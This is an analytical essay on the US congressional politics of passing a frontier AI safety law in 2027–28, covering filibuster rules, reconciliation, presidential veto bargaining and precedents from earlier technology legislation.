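The first two rows probably overstate what the 2026 election changed. If the nine Republicans whom Democrats replaced were already among the 13 most open to AI rules, the 60th vote would come from the same senator before and after the election. The election made passage easier only to the extent that Democrats replaced Republicans who would have voted no.

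Six Democrats could plausibly defect even though their party wants AI rules, because six Democratic senators represent California, New York and Illinois, the states whose frontier laws a federal ceiling would displace. One of them, Schumer, would be unlikely to bring up a bill he opposed. The example also exposes a weakness in the model. A senator could vote against the FRONTIER Act because it is too strict or because it overrides stricter state rules, and a single line cannot represent both objections.

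### Pivots or party leaders

Krehbiel's evidence comes partly from members who changed sides when Congress voted more than once on the same bill. The model predicts that leaders will concentrate on members near the pivots, and he found that those members were more likely to switch. He also found that Congress passed fewer important laws when the gridlock interval widened. The large coalitions that Curry and Lee found behind most new laws also fit the model, although leaders might seek broad support for other reasons.

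Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argue instead in *Setting the Agenda* (2005) that the majority party's main power is to keep bills it dislikes from coming to a vote. They found that the House very rarely passed a bill that most of the majority party voted against. Sean Gailmard and Jeffery Jenkins later found that this was rare in the Senate too, despite its weaker leadership.

The two theories give different reasons why AI bills stalled in 2025 and 2026. On the pivot account, the 13th most favorable Republican did not want them. If Cox and McCubbins are right, there might have been 60 votes for some bill that Thune never brought up. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill waited a year without a floor vote, so nobody can tell from its record which explanation is correct.

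In 2027, Schumer's control of the Senate schedule helps sponsors of strict rules, because he has promised AI legislation. He could also refuse a vote on a weak law with a broad ceiling, even if all 44 Republicans and 16 Democrats would vote for it. A successful bill probably needs both a majority of Democrats and at least four Republicans.

Fang-Yi Chiou and Lawrence Rothenberg compared versions of these theories in *When Pivotal Politics Meets Partisan Politics* (2003), using the record of important legislation. Pivots alone explained the record poorly. The fit improved when they assumed that parties could influence how their members voted. This makes Republican senators' individual views a less reliable guide to their votes, because a senator who privately favors testing may still vote no if Trump and Thune both ask them to.

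### Are there four Republicans?

The Senate has not held a roll-call vote on a frontier AI bill. The 99–1 vote in July 2025 only kept state laws in force, and many of the senators in that majority would oppose new federal duties. The best available evidence of support is who has sponsored or negotiated legislation, and it suggests that four Republicans who will still be in the Senate in January might support a bill.

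Josh Hawley of Missouri has gone furthest. In addition to the testing bill, he and Richard Blumenthal proposed a licensing regime in 2023. At a hearing in September 2026, he called for new AI regulation and promised a bill on liability for attacks by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes his position as at odds with much of his party and the White House. Jerry Moran of Kansas co-sponsored the 2024 bill that would have set up an office to review frontier models. Ted Cruz and Thune negotiated the Senate draft that included a power to block unsafe models.

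These four senators would be exactly enough to reach 60 votes, but they want different laws. Hawley fought the ban on state AI laws that Cruz championed. A bill that broadly barred states from setting stricter rules could win Cruz's vote but lose Hawley's, while a bill that left the states alone could do the opposite. Thune's support matters most, because a minority leader who backs a bill makes it politically safer for other Republicans to vote for it. If he supported one in 2027, it would probably get well over 60 votes.

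A strength 1 law, which would require disclosure and incident reporting, should be able to attract four Republican senators if it also limits state laws and the White House doesn't campaign against it. Industry would also resist this kind of law the least.

Support is harder to find for **strength 2**, independent testing with power to order corrections. Hawley's bill would make testing mandatory but does not include that power, and none of the other three has championed audits.

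**Strength 3.** Republicans have been more supportive of powers to block a model than of audits. An emergency power places no burden on companies in ordinary times, and senators can defend it on national security grounds. Four Republicans might accept a narrow emergency power in exchange for a ceiling on state laws. Very few would support licensing every frontier model before release, although Hawley proposed licensing in 2023.

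On September 10, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week. Five days later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was still hard to reach and that Trump opposed regulation. His opposition makes it harder to find the first four votes and, later, the other 11, because most Republican senators would rather not vote for a bill their own president has promised to veto.

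### Why reconciliation can't carry these rules

Budget reconciliation avoids the filibuster because it limits Senate debate to 20 hours. The Byrd rule keeps these bills to budget matters by allowing any senator to object to a provision as "extraneous". The presiding officer rules on the objection, normally following the advice of the parliamentarian, the Senate's nonpartisan expert on its rules. If the objection succeeds, the provision is removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it.

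The rule has six tests, and AI safety duties would have trouble passing two of them. A provision is extraneous if it changes neither federal spending nor revenue, or if its effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its other effects.

A provision requiring developers to have independent auditors test each frontier model would fail the first test, because the developers would pay the auditors and federal spending and revenue wouldn't change. Sponsors could add a fine of $1 million a day, which would bring in revenue, but the provision's purpose would still be to make companies test their models, so it would very likely fail the second test. Sponsors could also give a government laboratory $500 million to do the testing. The money could stay in the bill, but the requirement that developers hand over their models would be a separate provision and would probably be removed.

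Past rulings make a generous reading of the reconciliation rules unlikely. In 2021 the parliamentarian advised that a $15 minimum wage did not qualify for reconciliation, although the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would add $54 billion to deficits over ten years. In 2017 Republicans used reconciliation to cut the penalty for going without health insurance to zero, but they left the legal requirement to have insurance in place.

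Congress might come closer to meeting the rules for reconciliation by taxing the sale of access to frontier models and giving a large credit to developers whose models had passed independent tests. The tax would clearly raise revenue, though the parliamentarian might still call the testing condition incidental. Senate Republicans used a similar device in 2025 when they rewrote their ban on state AI laws as a condition on broadband money. The tax would reward testing without requiring it, so it would not clearly count as a binding statute. The president would also have to sign the bill, so Democrats could not use reconciliation to bypass Trump.

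### How 51 senators could end the filibuster

A formal change to the Senate's rules could face its own filibuster, but a majority can change what the existing rules mean. To do this, the majority leader claims, contrary to the written rule, that ending debate on a bill takes only a simple majority. The presiding officer rejects the claim, and the leader appeals. If a majority of senators vote to overturn the ruling, their decision becomes the precedent for later votes. Senators call this the nuclear option, and both parties have used it for nominations.

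Ending the filibuster in 2027 will take 51 Democratic votes, because Vice President JD Vance would break a tie in the Republicans' favor. Schumer can therefore lose five members of his caucus. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) lists four who have publicly opposed outright abolition: John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, Jacky Rosen of Nevada, Mark Warner of Virginia and Angus King of Maine. That leaves 52 votes if no one else objects.

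More limited changes have broader support, according to Independent Voter News. One is a talking filibuster, under which opponents would have to keep speaking on the floor. Once they stopped, the Senate could vote on the bill by simple majority. For a frontier AI bill, much would depend on how badly Schumer wanted it. Forty-four Republicans could take turns for weeks, and Democrats would have to stay nearby, because the Senate needs 51 members present to do business if anyone demands a quorum. A leader might give up a month of floor time for voting rights or health care but not for AI auditing.

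Another option is a carve-out, which would exempt certain kinds of bill from the 60-vote threshold. This would help a frontier AI bill only if Democrats included AI in the exemption, and the usual candidate has been voting rights. But each exception makes the next one easier to justify. *Senate Dems' brewing filibuster debate* (Phillips, 2026) quotes Sarah Binder's view from a few years ago that it may be only a matter of time before the legislative filibuster ends.

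Schumer has avoided taking a side on ending the filibuster. *Schumer evades question on ending filibuster after being elected Democratic Senate leader* (Stella, 2026) reports that Chris Van Hollen campaigned for leader on ending it and lost by 38 votes to 12. After the vote, Schumer said only that the caucus would discuss the question at great length. Van Hollen's defeat is weak evidence of senators' views on either the filibuster or AI.

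### The Republicans who wouldn't end it

Republicans could have ended the filibuster in 2025 or 2026, and Trump repeatedly told them to so that they could pass the SAVE America Act, a bill to tighten voting rules. In July he insisted that Thune already had the votes. *John Thune Isn't Bowing to Trump's Pressure* (Elliott, 2026) describes the exchange as part of an increasingly strained relationship. In September Trump warned that Democrats would abolish the rule if Republicans didn't, and that he would then be the last Republican president.

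Some Republicans agreed with him. Mike Lee of Utah, who joined 60 other senators in signing a 2017 letter defending the filibuster, now leads the campaign against it. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin blames the 60-vote rule for much of the Senate's failure to govern. In *Move to End the Filibuster Now* (2026), he writes that only six of 180 spending bills have passed on time since 2011. He concedes that the rule has also stopped many bad bills.

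Most of his colleagues were unmoved. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska joked about printing her refusal on a T-shirt, and John Curtis of Utah ruled out ever supporting a change. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota complained that 25 or 30 other Republican opponents would not state their opposition publicly, which made it look as if only four or five senators stood in Trump's way. According to *Breaking the Filibuster* (Fahlberg, 2026), the White House did only limited outreach to senators and did not run a full lobbying campaign.

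The episode shows that Senate Republicans will sometimes refuse a direct demand from Trump. In this case, though, they were protecting the power they would have in a future minority, and much of their resistance was private. Voting for AI rules that Trump opposed would not protect that power, and the vote would be public.

Republicans can still end the filibuster before January 3, but they now have less reason to. They could pass bills by simple majority for a few weeks, and then 56 Democrats would have the same power.

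Republicans are struggling to use even the powers they already have. After the election Thune promised longer hours and more votes, according to Political Wire's *John Thune Vows to Maximize Lame Duck Push* (2026). By November 19 the Senate had 17 working days left. It was confirming judges, which takes a simple majority, but several of Trump's other nominees had run into trouble. A final reconciliation bill with $350 billion for defense was also losing support. *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (Santaliz, 2026) reports that many Republicans didn't want to spend their last days in power adding to the debt.

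The situation in the House was worse. Rosenberg (2026) reports in *Republican Hopes Fade for Passing Major Lame-Duck Priorities* that nine Republicans missed every vote in one week of November, which left their party without a working majority. Leaders canceled a procedural vote after 14 Republicans did not appear.

Republican absences would hurt a frontier AI bill less in these weeks because it would draw votes from both parties, and a united Republican conference would need only seven Democrats for cloture. But Democrats can get better terms by waiting until January. Unless negotiators have an agreed text ready to attach to a larger bill, the proposals of 2026 will almost certainly lapse.

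### What it would take to abolish the filibuster

The political scientist Jonathan Bernstein argues that ending the filibuster requires unified government and a Senate majority in the mid-fifties. Political Wire's *The End of the Filibuster* (2026) quotes him as saying that 56 seats is close to the perfect number. With that many, Democrats could lose several members on a rules change and still win, but they couldn't reach 60 votes on most bills because Lisa Murkowski is the only plausible Republican vote. Bernstein expects the filibuster in its present form to end if Democrats win the presidency in 2028.

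The best test is the Congress of 2021–22. Democrats had unified government, but with only 50 senators they relied on Vice President Kamala Harris to break ties. In January 2022 they tried to get around the filibuster for a voting rights bill and lost 48–52, because Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema voted with the Republicans. This fits Bernstein's claim that a thin majority is not enough. On a simple count, though, 52 Democrats would have been enough, since the same two defections would have left 50 votes and Harris to break the tie.

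The requirement of a majority in the mid-fifties probably allows for senators who oppose the change but haven't said so publicly. When two senators are certain to sink a change, colleagues with doubts can vote for it knowing it will fail. Cramer's description of the Republicans suggests that private opponents can be several times as numerous as public ones. Of the four Democrats now on record against abolition, King, Rosen and Warner voted for the narrower change in 2022. Fetterman campaigned that year to eliminate the filibuster and has since called his old position "horribly wrong".

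Bernstein's two conditions also haven't been enough to end the legislative filibuster in the past. Republicans had unified government and 55 senators in 2005–06, and Democrats had unified government and 58 to 60 senators for most of 2009–10, but neither party abolished it. Attitudes have changed a lot since then, at least among Democrats. Even so, a Democratic victory in 2028 would make abolition likely rather than certain, and only if the party kept a comfortable Senate majority.

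### Why abolition before 2029 would gain little

The 60-vote rule would change the outcome for a strict AI bill only if Trump accepted the bill and nearly every Republican senator rejected it, which is hard to imagine. Suppose Democrats ended the filibuster in February 2027 and passed such a bill with 51 votes. If Trump vetoed it, they would need 67 votes to override him, and any bill with 67 supporters could have survived a filibuster anyway. If Trump was willing to sign it, at least four Republican senators would almost certainly be willing to vote for it.

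Abolishing the filibuster would also make it easier to weaken AI regulation. If Republicans won unified control in 2028, they could repeal a federal AI law by simple majority, or block state laws without imposing any federal duties. Fetterman makes a broader version of this argument when he calls the filibuster a defense against Trump.

Tomasky (2026), in *Why Now—Not 2028—Is the Right Time for Dems to Reform the Filibuster*, argues instead that a Democratic Senate and a Republican president make this the right time to act. There is some sense in this. Because the president could veto their bills, Democrats would gain little from reform immediately, so it would look less like a grab for power. A Democratic president taking office in 2029 would also have the new rule from the first day, without spending the early months fighting over it. But most of the benefit for AI legislation would not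 arrive until 2029.

The main exception is a bill that the president can't easily refuse. Without the filibuster, Democrats could put AI duties into a defense or government funding bill without any Republican votes, and Trump would have to accept them or veto the whole bill. This could win concessions that a freestanding AI bill would not. But Trump has shown he will hold up popular legislation over an unrelated dispute. Willis (2026), in *Frenzied Trump warns he'll become 'last Republican president'*, reports that Trump's anger over the filibuster contributed to his refusal to sign a bipartisan housing bill that Republicans overwhelmingly supported.

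## The president's veto and the two-thirds override

A frontier AI bill with 60 votes in the Senate will need either Trump's signature or the votes of seven more senators and two-thirds of the House. Presidents usually win veto fights, but most of the veto's influence comes earlier, when members of Congress judge what the president might accept.

### The record

The U.S. Senate's *Summary of Bills Vetoed, 1789-present* lists 2,597 vetoes through January 2025, including 1,066 pocket vetoes, which Congress can't override. The table covers the rest, known as regular vetoes.

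| Period | Regular vetoes | Overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1789 to January 2025 | 1,531 | 112 | 7% |
| April 1945 to January 2025 | 519 | 53 | 10% |
| January 1969 to January 2025 | 238 | 39 | 16% |
| Trump's first term | 10 | 1 | 10% |

The override rate is higher in later periods partly because presidents used to veto many trivial bills. Cameron's *The Presidential Veto* gives two examples from June 1947. Harry Truman vetoed the Taft-Hartley Act, one of the most important labor laws of the century, and Congress overrode him within days. A week after that veto, he vetoed a bill to help the guardian of one child, and nobody challenged him. Each counts as one veto in the override rate. Such private bills later became rare, so the 16% rate since 1969 is the best guide to a bill that matters.

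Trump vetoed no bills in 2017 and 2018, when Republicans held both chambers. After Democrats won the House, he issued ten vetoes. Eight blocked joint resolutions against his administration's actions, such as arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the emergency he declared to pay for a border wall. Congress overrode only his veto of the annual defense bill, in January 2021.

Trump issued the first vetoes of his second term in December 2025, rejecting a bill to help pay for a water pipeline in Colorado and another to expand the land of the Miccosukee Tribe in Florida. Both bills had passed with no recorded votes against them, but the House failed to override either veto in January 2026.

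### Why these numbers mislead

The low override rate makes presidents look stronger than they are, because a president who expects to lose an override vote often signs the bill. In 2017 Congress passed sanctions on Russia by 419–3 in the House and 98–2 in the Senate. Trump called the bill "seriously flawed" but signed it, so it doesn't appear in the veto statistics.

Congress also sends the president some popular bills that it knows can't survive a veto, in order to make the president reject them. Political scientists call this the blame game. Cameron's standard example is the family leave bill that George H. W. Bush vetoed. These bills typically pass on a party-line vote shortly before a presidential election. They lower the override rate but provide little evidence of what happens when a bill has nearly two-thirds support.

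By Cameron's count, Congress tried to override about half of all regular vetoes from 1945 to 1992, and about 80% of those on consequential bills under divided government. About 45% of all attempts succeeded. If that success rate also applied to the consequential bills, Congress overrode roughly 36% of those vetoes (0.80 × 0.45).

Counting vetoes misses the bills that Congress weakened or abandoned to avoid a veto. In the Democratic Congresses that Edwards and colleagues studied, fewer than 5% of the bills that Republican presidents opposed became law, compared with roughly 36% of those they vetoed. The gap suggests that most opposed bills never reached the president's desk.

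Vetoes will probably be common in 2027–28. In Cameron's model, a president facing an opposition House issues about 7.5 regular vetoes per Congress if the opposition holds half the seats, plus about one more for each percentage point above that. Democrats will hold 60% of the House, which implies about 17 vetoes. The model uses data only through 2008 and may predict too many. It implies about 14 vetoes for Barack Obama's last two years, when Republicans held both chambers, but he issued ten.

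### How veto bargaining works

In the simplest model of the veto, Congress makes one offer. The president signs the bill if it's better than current law and vetoes it otherwise. If Congress knows exactly what the president wants, it writes the strictest bill the president will accept, so the veto shapes the law even though it is never used.

Actual vetoes happen largely because Congress is unsure what the president will accept. In Cameron's model of "sequential veto bargaining", this uncertainty plays out in stages:

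1. Congress passes a demanding bill that the president might sign.
2. The president signs it or vetoes it. A veto may be sincere, or it may be a bluff to get a better offer.
3. Congress concludes that the president is probably harder to satisfy than it had hoped.
4. It passes a softer version, unless the effort has collapsed in the meantime.

A president who vetoes an acceptable bill in the hope of a better one may never get another, and that risk limits bluffing. The risk is greatest for minor bills, because congressional leaders seldom give them floor time twice.

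Congress can instead ignore the president and write the bill for the member whose vote would complete a two-thirds majority. If an override narrowly fails, sponsors using this strategy have no reason to make concessions to the president and may pass the same text again, hoping for a few more votes.

Cameron found that presidents vetoed only about 2% of the bills Congress passed between 1945 and 1992, but up to 20% of the most important ones under divided government. Wikisum's *Cameron*, a set of student notes on his book *Veto Bargaining*, reports that Congress made concessions in 80% of the bills it passed again after a veto. Bargaining over important bills rarely broke down completely. So a major AI bill vetoed in 2027 could still pass later, though probably in a weaker form.

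Bill Clinton vetoed two Republican versions of welfare reform in the winter of 1995–96 and signed a third in August 1996, after Republicans had added money for child care and separated the bill from their overhaul of Medicaid.

A veto threat can have the same effect as a veto. Cameron describes presidents constantly threatening to veto important bills under divided government, and finds that Congress often compromises in response. The threats are informative partly because presidents don't make them about every bill. If a president has attacked several AI bills but says nothing about another, its sponsors can reasonably take the silence as a good sign.

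Gilmour points out in *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes* that uncertainty about the president can't explain a veto that everyone expected when the bill passed. Democrats will have reasons to provoke a Trump veto before the 2028 election. A study by Tim Groseclose and Nolan McCarty, which Cameron cites, found that major vetoes under divided government lowered the president's approval. If Democrats expect to win the White House, they may also prefer to have Trump veto a popular bill than sign a modest one.

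### A worked example

Suppose the sponsors of a testing mandate rate bills on the scale from the earlier pivot model, which runs from 0 (no federal rules) to 10 (full licensing). Each step up the scale makes a bill one point better for them and one point worse for Trump. He most prefers 0, so he will veto any bill that only adds duties. He would dislike a softer mandate less, but he would still prefer no law.

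Preemption changes this because it gives Trump something he wants. In a hypothetical example, a ceiling on state AI laws makes a bill worth two points less to its sponsors. The ceiling might be worth four points to Trump or seven, and the sponsors don't know which. He will sign a bill only if it is worth at least zero to him.

| Bill, with a ceiling on state laws | Worth to sponsors | Worth to Trump if he values the ceiling at 4 | Worth to Trump if he values the ceiling at 7 |
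|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing with power to block a release (7 on the scale) | 5 | −3 | 0 |
| Independent testing with orders to fix problems (5) | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Yearly audits with published results (4) | 2 | 0 | 3 |

If Trump values the ceiling at 4, he'll sign only the audit bill. If he values it at 7, he could accept any of the three, but he still has a reason to veto the strictest one. If there is a two-thirds chance that Congress will send him the audit bill after a veto, and that bill is worth three points to him, vetoing is worth two points on average (⅔ × 3), while signing the strictest bill is worth zero.

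The testing bill in the middle row is worth two points to him right away, so he gains nothing by bluffing. If the sponsors think there's an even chance that he values the ceiling at 7, opening with that bill is worth this much to them:

½ × 3 + ½ × ⅔ × 2 ≈ 2.2 points

Passing the audit bill immediately would be worth two points. The gamble is slightly better, but only because the sponsors think Trump may badly want preemption. If they put the chance of that below 40%, they should start with the audits. Neither option gets them the power to block a release, even though Trump would have accepted it if he badly wanted preemption.

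I have invented these numbers, but one lesson doesn't depend on them.

 

A deal is possible only if Trump wants the ceiling more than the sponsors want to avoid it. If Democrats from states with their own frontier laws valued those laws at five points and Trump valued the ceiling at four, no version of the bill would satisfy both sides.

### Eleven senators and about thirty representatives

If every member votes and every Democrat is in favor, an override requires the votes of 28 to 30 House Republicans, about one in six, and 11 Republican senators, one in four. The Senate is therefore probably the harder chamber.

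Absences could help. Let *x* be the number of Republican senators who vote to override and *A* the number who stay away. With all 56 Democrats voting yes, the override succeeds if the yes votes are at least double the no votes:

56 + *x* ≥ 2 × (44 − *x* − *A*)

This simplifies to *x* ≥ (32 − 2*A*) ÷ 3. If nobody is absent, *x* must be at least 11. If four Republicans are absent, it must be at least eight. Every three Republican absences therefore reduce the number of votes needed to override by two. In the House, 15 Republican absences would reduce the requirement from 28–30 to 18–20. A Republican who wants the bill but fears Trump can help it by missing the vote, though Trump might recognize the motive if the absence is well publicized.

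Sponsors also have some control over timing. The Constitution requires the chamber where the bill started to "reconsider" it after a veto but doesn't define the word. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Vetoes, 1789-Present*, the chamber can vote immediately, postpone the vote or send the bill back to committee. Democrats could hold a vetoed AI bill for months and call the vote after a serious incident, as long as the same Congress was still sitting.

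### When Republicans have voted against Trump

The table compares past Republican defections with what an override would take in the 120th Congress.

| Vote | Result | Republicans who opposed Trump | Enough in the 120th Congress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| House override, border emergency, March 2019 | 248–181 | 14 | No |
| House override, defense bill, December 2020 | 322–87 | 109 | Yes |
| Senate override, defense bill, January 2021 | 81–13 | About 40 | Yes |
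| Senate vote to end tariffs on Canada, October 2025 | 50–46 | 4 | No |
| House override, Colorado pipeline, January 2026 | 248–177 | 35 | Yes |
| House override, Miccosukee land, January 2026 | 236–188 | 24 | No |

Congress has overridden a Trump veto only once so far, on the defense bill, which had unusual advantages. Congress had passed a defense bill every year for six decades, this one included a pay raise for troops, and Trump had just lost an election. He also objected that the bill did not repeal a law that protects internet platforms from lawsuits. A frontier AI bill would have no such tradition, and Trump's term runs until January 2029.

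Even then, seven Republican senators voted to sustain the veto, including Josh Hawley and Ted Cruz, two of the four Republicans most likely to support a frontier AI law. John Thune voted to override. Senators who would help a bill overcome a filibuster may not vote to override a veto by a president of their own party.

The Colorado vote is more encouraging for sponsors. Thirty-five House Republicans voted to override a president of their own party over a local water project, and the same number would be enough in 2027. But some of them will have left, and the Democratic gains probably removed many Republicans from competitive districts, who had the most reason to cross party lines. Most House Republicans also voted to sustain the veto, even though they had let the bill through without objection. A large initial majority for an AI bill would therefore be weak evidence that it could survive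 a veto.

### What Trump has said

Trump has opposed new AI rules but has not ruled out all legislation. On September 13, 2026, a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, reporters in Ireland asked Trump about regulation. He said "we can put guardrails", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and stressed the race with China.

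He was firmer the next day, claiming that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He also said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things. Later that month he told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports. That speech is weaker evidence of his position on a domestic law, since he was objecting to international control.

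On September 29, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed an accord that includes internal and external reviews of the technology, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump could cite the accord to argue that legislation is unnecessary. Sponsors of a bill to make those reviews mandatory could also cite it, since their bill would build on an accord he has already endorsed.

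Two days before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto". Sanders (2026), in *Trump says he'll become 'Mr. Veto' if Democrats win midterms*, quotes him predicting that Democrats would make a deal after "a month or two" of vetoes. This is close to Cameron's model, with Trump expecting all the concessions to come from Democrats. It suggests that sponsors shouldn't treat an early veto as his final answer. But he was talking about Democratic bills in general, and he may care more about AI than about most other issues.

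Trump has not softened since losing Congress. Two days after the election, he posted that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his preferred name for AI, and that only foolish leaders would turn down the riches it brings (Porter, 2026, *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to 'Foolish' Leaders*). The post was mainly a defense of data centers and didn't mention testing or reporting by frontier developers.

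Trump might accept a kill switch more readily than regular testing. The Lieu–Moran bill would let his own officials order a shutdown, and he already takes credit for restraining Anthropic. The idea also has support among conservative Republicans. John Kennedy of Louisiana proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers to let humans shut their systems down, but the Senate blocked it in September (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Kennedy was another of the seven Republicans who voted to sustain Trump's veto in 2021.

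Trump may still prefer to act without a statute. Sanders reports that White House officials spent months planning how he could pursue his agenda without Congress. The FRONTIER Act would limit the improvised controls his administration used against Anthropic, so he would give up some freedom of action by signing it.

### Reasons he might sign

The best reason is preemption. In his executive order of December 2025, Trump told his advisers to draft legislation for a single national AI policy that would override state laws. He can't achieve that alone, and a Democratic Congress is very unlikely to give it to him without getting something in return.

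In June 2026 the White House offered to support online safety laws, including the Kids Online Safety Act and federal age verification, in return for blocking state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). The offer shows that Trump was willing to accept some new rules for technology companies to get preemption even when Republicans controlled Congress, and Democrats can now ask for more. It doesn't show that he would accept mandatory testing, because none of the online safety laws would regulate frontier models as such.

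Trump could also defend signing a bill with a national standard by presenting it as something the industry wanted. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all called for more government oversight in September. But companies that support oversight in general may fight a particular audit or shutdown power.

The election gave Republicans a reason to change course. Porter reports that promises to regulate AI and opposition to data centers were central to Democrats' winning campaigns in Nevada, Texas and Ohio. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group quoted by Giella, said that 81% of voters in its poll wanted candidates who support AI safety, but few people would tell a pollster that they oppose safety.

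Trump won't face voters again, but every House Republican who wants to keep their seat will in 2028. So will Thune and Jerry Moran if they seek new terms, while Hawley and Cruz aren't up for reelection until 2030. Republicans worried about losing more seats could press Trump to sign a modest bill to keep Democrats from campaigning on the issue.

However, Trump may not want to sign a law that investors could blame for another fall in stocks. Global stocks fell to 18-month lows in the week of the election, amid fears that the new Congress would slow AI, and he blamed Democrats. House Speaker Mike Johnson also gave Republicans a reason to resist when he said in September that rushing to regulate would lose the race with China, according to Duster (2026), in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*.

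If Trump vetoes the bill, Republicans who need his support in a primary have good reason to sustain the veto until that primary is over. They may therefore be safest breaking with him in the second half of 2028, after most primaries, or in the weeks after the November election. By then sponsors would have little time to revise a vetoed bill and pass it again.

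## How earlier technology laws got through Congress

Since the 1990s Congress has several times put enforceable duties on technology companies, including three times under divided government. The president was willing to sign all three laws, and two passed as part of a much larger bill.

The reference class, or set of comparable past cases, contains ten campaigns, each to pass some version of a particular law. Seven succeeded, and three had produced no law by late 2026.

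### Seven laws that passed

In the table, a bill counts as serious if it cleared a committee or subcommittee, passed a chamber or became law. The years run from the introduction of the first serious bill, and the next column counts the two-year Congresses with at least one such bill.

| Law | Party control | Years to enactment | Congresses tried | House vote | Senate vote | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
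| Telecommunications Act, 1996 | Divided | 2.2 | 2 | 414–16 | 91–5 | Alone |
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, 1998 | Divided | 0.3 | 1 | 333–95 | 65–29 | In a spending bill |
| CAN-SPAM Act, 2003 | Unified | 4.2 | 3 | 392–5 | 97–0 | Alone |
| FOSTA, 2018 | Unified | 1.0 | 1 | 388–25 | 97–2 | Alone |
| TikTok divestment law, 2024 | Divided | 1.2 | 1 | 360–58 | 79–18 | In a foreign aid package |
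| Take It Down Act, 2025 | Unified | 0.9 | 2 | 409–2 | No recorded vote | Alone |
| GENIUS Act, 2025 | Unified | 2.0 | 2 | 308–122 | 68–30 | Alone |

Most of the votes were lopsided. Even the GENIUS Act, which sets reserve and disclosure rules for companies that issue stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to a currency), got 68 votes in the Senate. The four laws passed under unified government were all standalone bills. The three passed under divided government all came in the second year of a Congress, which would be 2028 for the next Congress, but three cases are too few to rely on.

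Companies wanted many of these laws or had stopped fighting them. Phone and cable companies wanted the 1996 act because it let them enter each other's markets, and in return local phone companies had to open their networks to competitors. Large internet companies first resisted FOSTA, which exposes websites to lawsuits and prosecution for facilitating sex trafficking, but their main trade group endorsed a revised version. TikTok fought the law aimed at it throughout, but it had few allies. None of the seven laws put new duties on the largest American technology companies when those companies were united in opposing it.

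The closest precedent for the bargain in the FRONTIER Act is CAN-SPAM. It required commercial emailers to identify themselves honestly and let people opt out, and it overrode most state spam laws. California had just passed a stricter law that banned commercial email to anyone who hadn't agreed to receive it. That law would have taken effect on January 1, 2004, and Congress made its weaker rules effective the same day. Companies had a strong reason to want a federal law quickly. AI developers have less reason to hurry, because California's SB 53 mostly requires things the leading companies already do.

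An early veto threat does not always stop a bill from becoming law. In mid-1995, Bill Clinton said he would veto the House version of the Telecommunications Act, partly because he thought it would let media ownership become too concentrated. Negotiators changed the bill over the following months, and he signed it in February 1996.

### Privacy and competition bills that stalled

Federal privacy legislation came closest to passing in 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act 53–2. The bill never reached the floor. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi objected that it would override parts of California's privacy law, and Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement too weak.

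In 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, agreed on a new bill. A subcommittee approved it, but House Republican leaders opposed it. The full committee then abruptly canceled its meeting to consider the bill, according to Feiner's *A meeting to consider a bipartisan privacy bill just crumbled*.

The current bill, the SECURE Data Act, has less support from Democrats than either of those. It came out of a working group that House Republicans set up in February 2025 (Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, *SECURE Data Act*, 2026). It would override almost all state privacy laws, and a House subcommittee split along party lines over it at a hearing in June (StateScoop, 2026). LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026) lists no action since the bill's referral to committee in April. Democrats will run that committee from January, so the bill is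 unlikely to advance in its present form.

Like the frontier AI bills, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act targets only a handful of very large companies. It would stop the biggest online platforms from favoring their own products over those of businesses that depend on them. A Senate committee approved the bill 16–6 in January 2022, and the companies spent heavily to stop it. Chuck Schumer, who was majority leader then and will be again in January, never brought it to a floor vote. Supporters insisted they had 60 votes, but he doubted it.

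The act's sponsors reintroduced it without success in 2023 and tried again on June 10, 2026. U.S. Congress' *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to the Judiciary Committee. Chuck Grassley, the lead Republican sponsor, chairs that committee, but a chair's sponsorship has not been enough so far. The new version covers only platforms with at least $175 billion in average annual revenue. It also denies enforcers any authority to dictate how companies develop AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Lower Prices, Expand Consumer Choice*.

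### The TikTok law

The TikTok law took 50 days from introduction to signature, after several years of failed attempts. American officials feared that the Chinese government could use ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to collect data on Americans or shape what they saw. Donald Trump tried to ban the app by executive order in 2020, but courts blocked him. In March 2023 a House committee approved, on a party-line vote, a bill that would have led to a ban, but the bill went no further.

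Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, then spent months drafting a replacement with help from the Justice Department. They introduced the bill on March 5, 2024. It gave ByteDance about six months to sell TikTok. If ByteDance didn't sell, American app stores and hosting companies would have to stop carrying the app.

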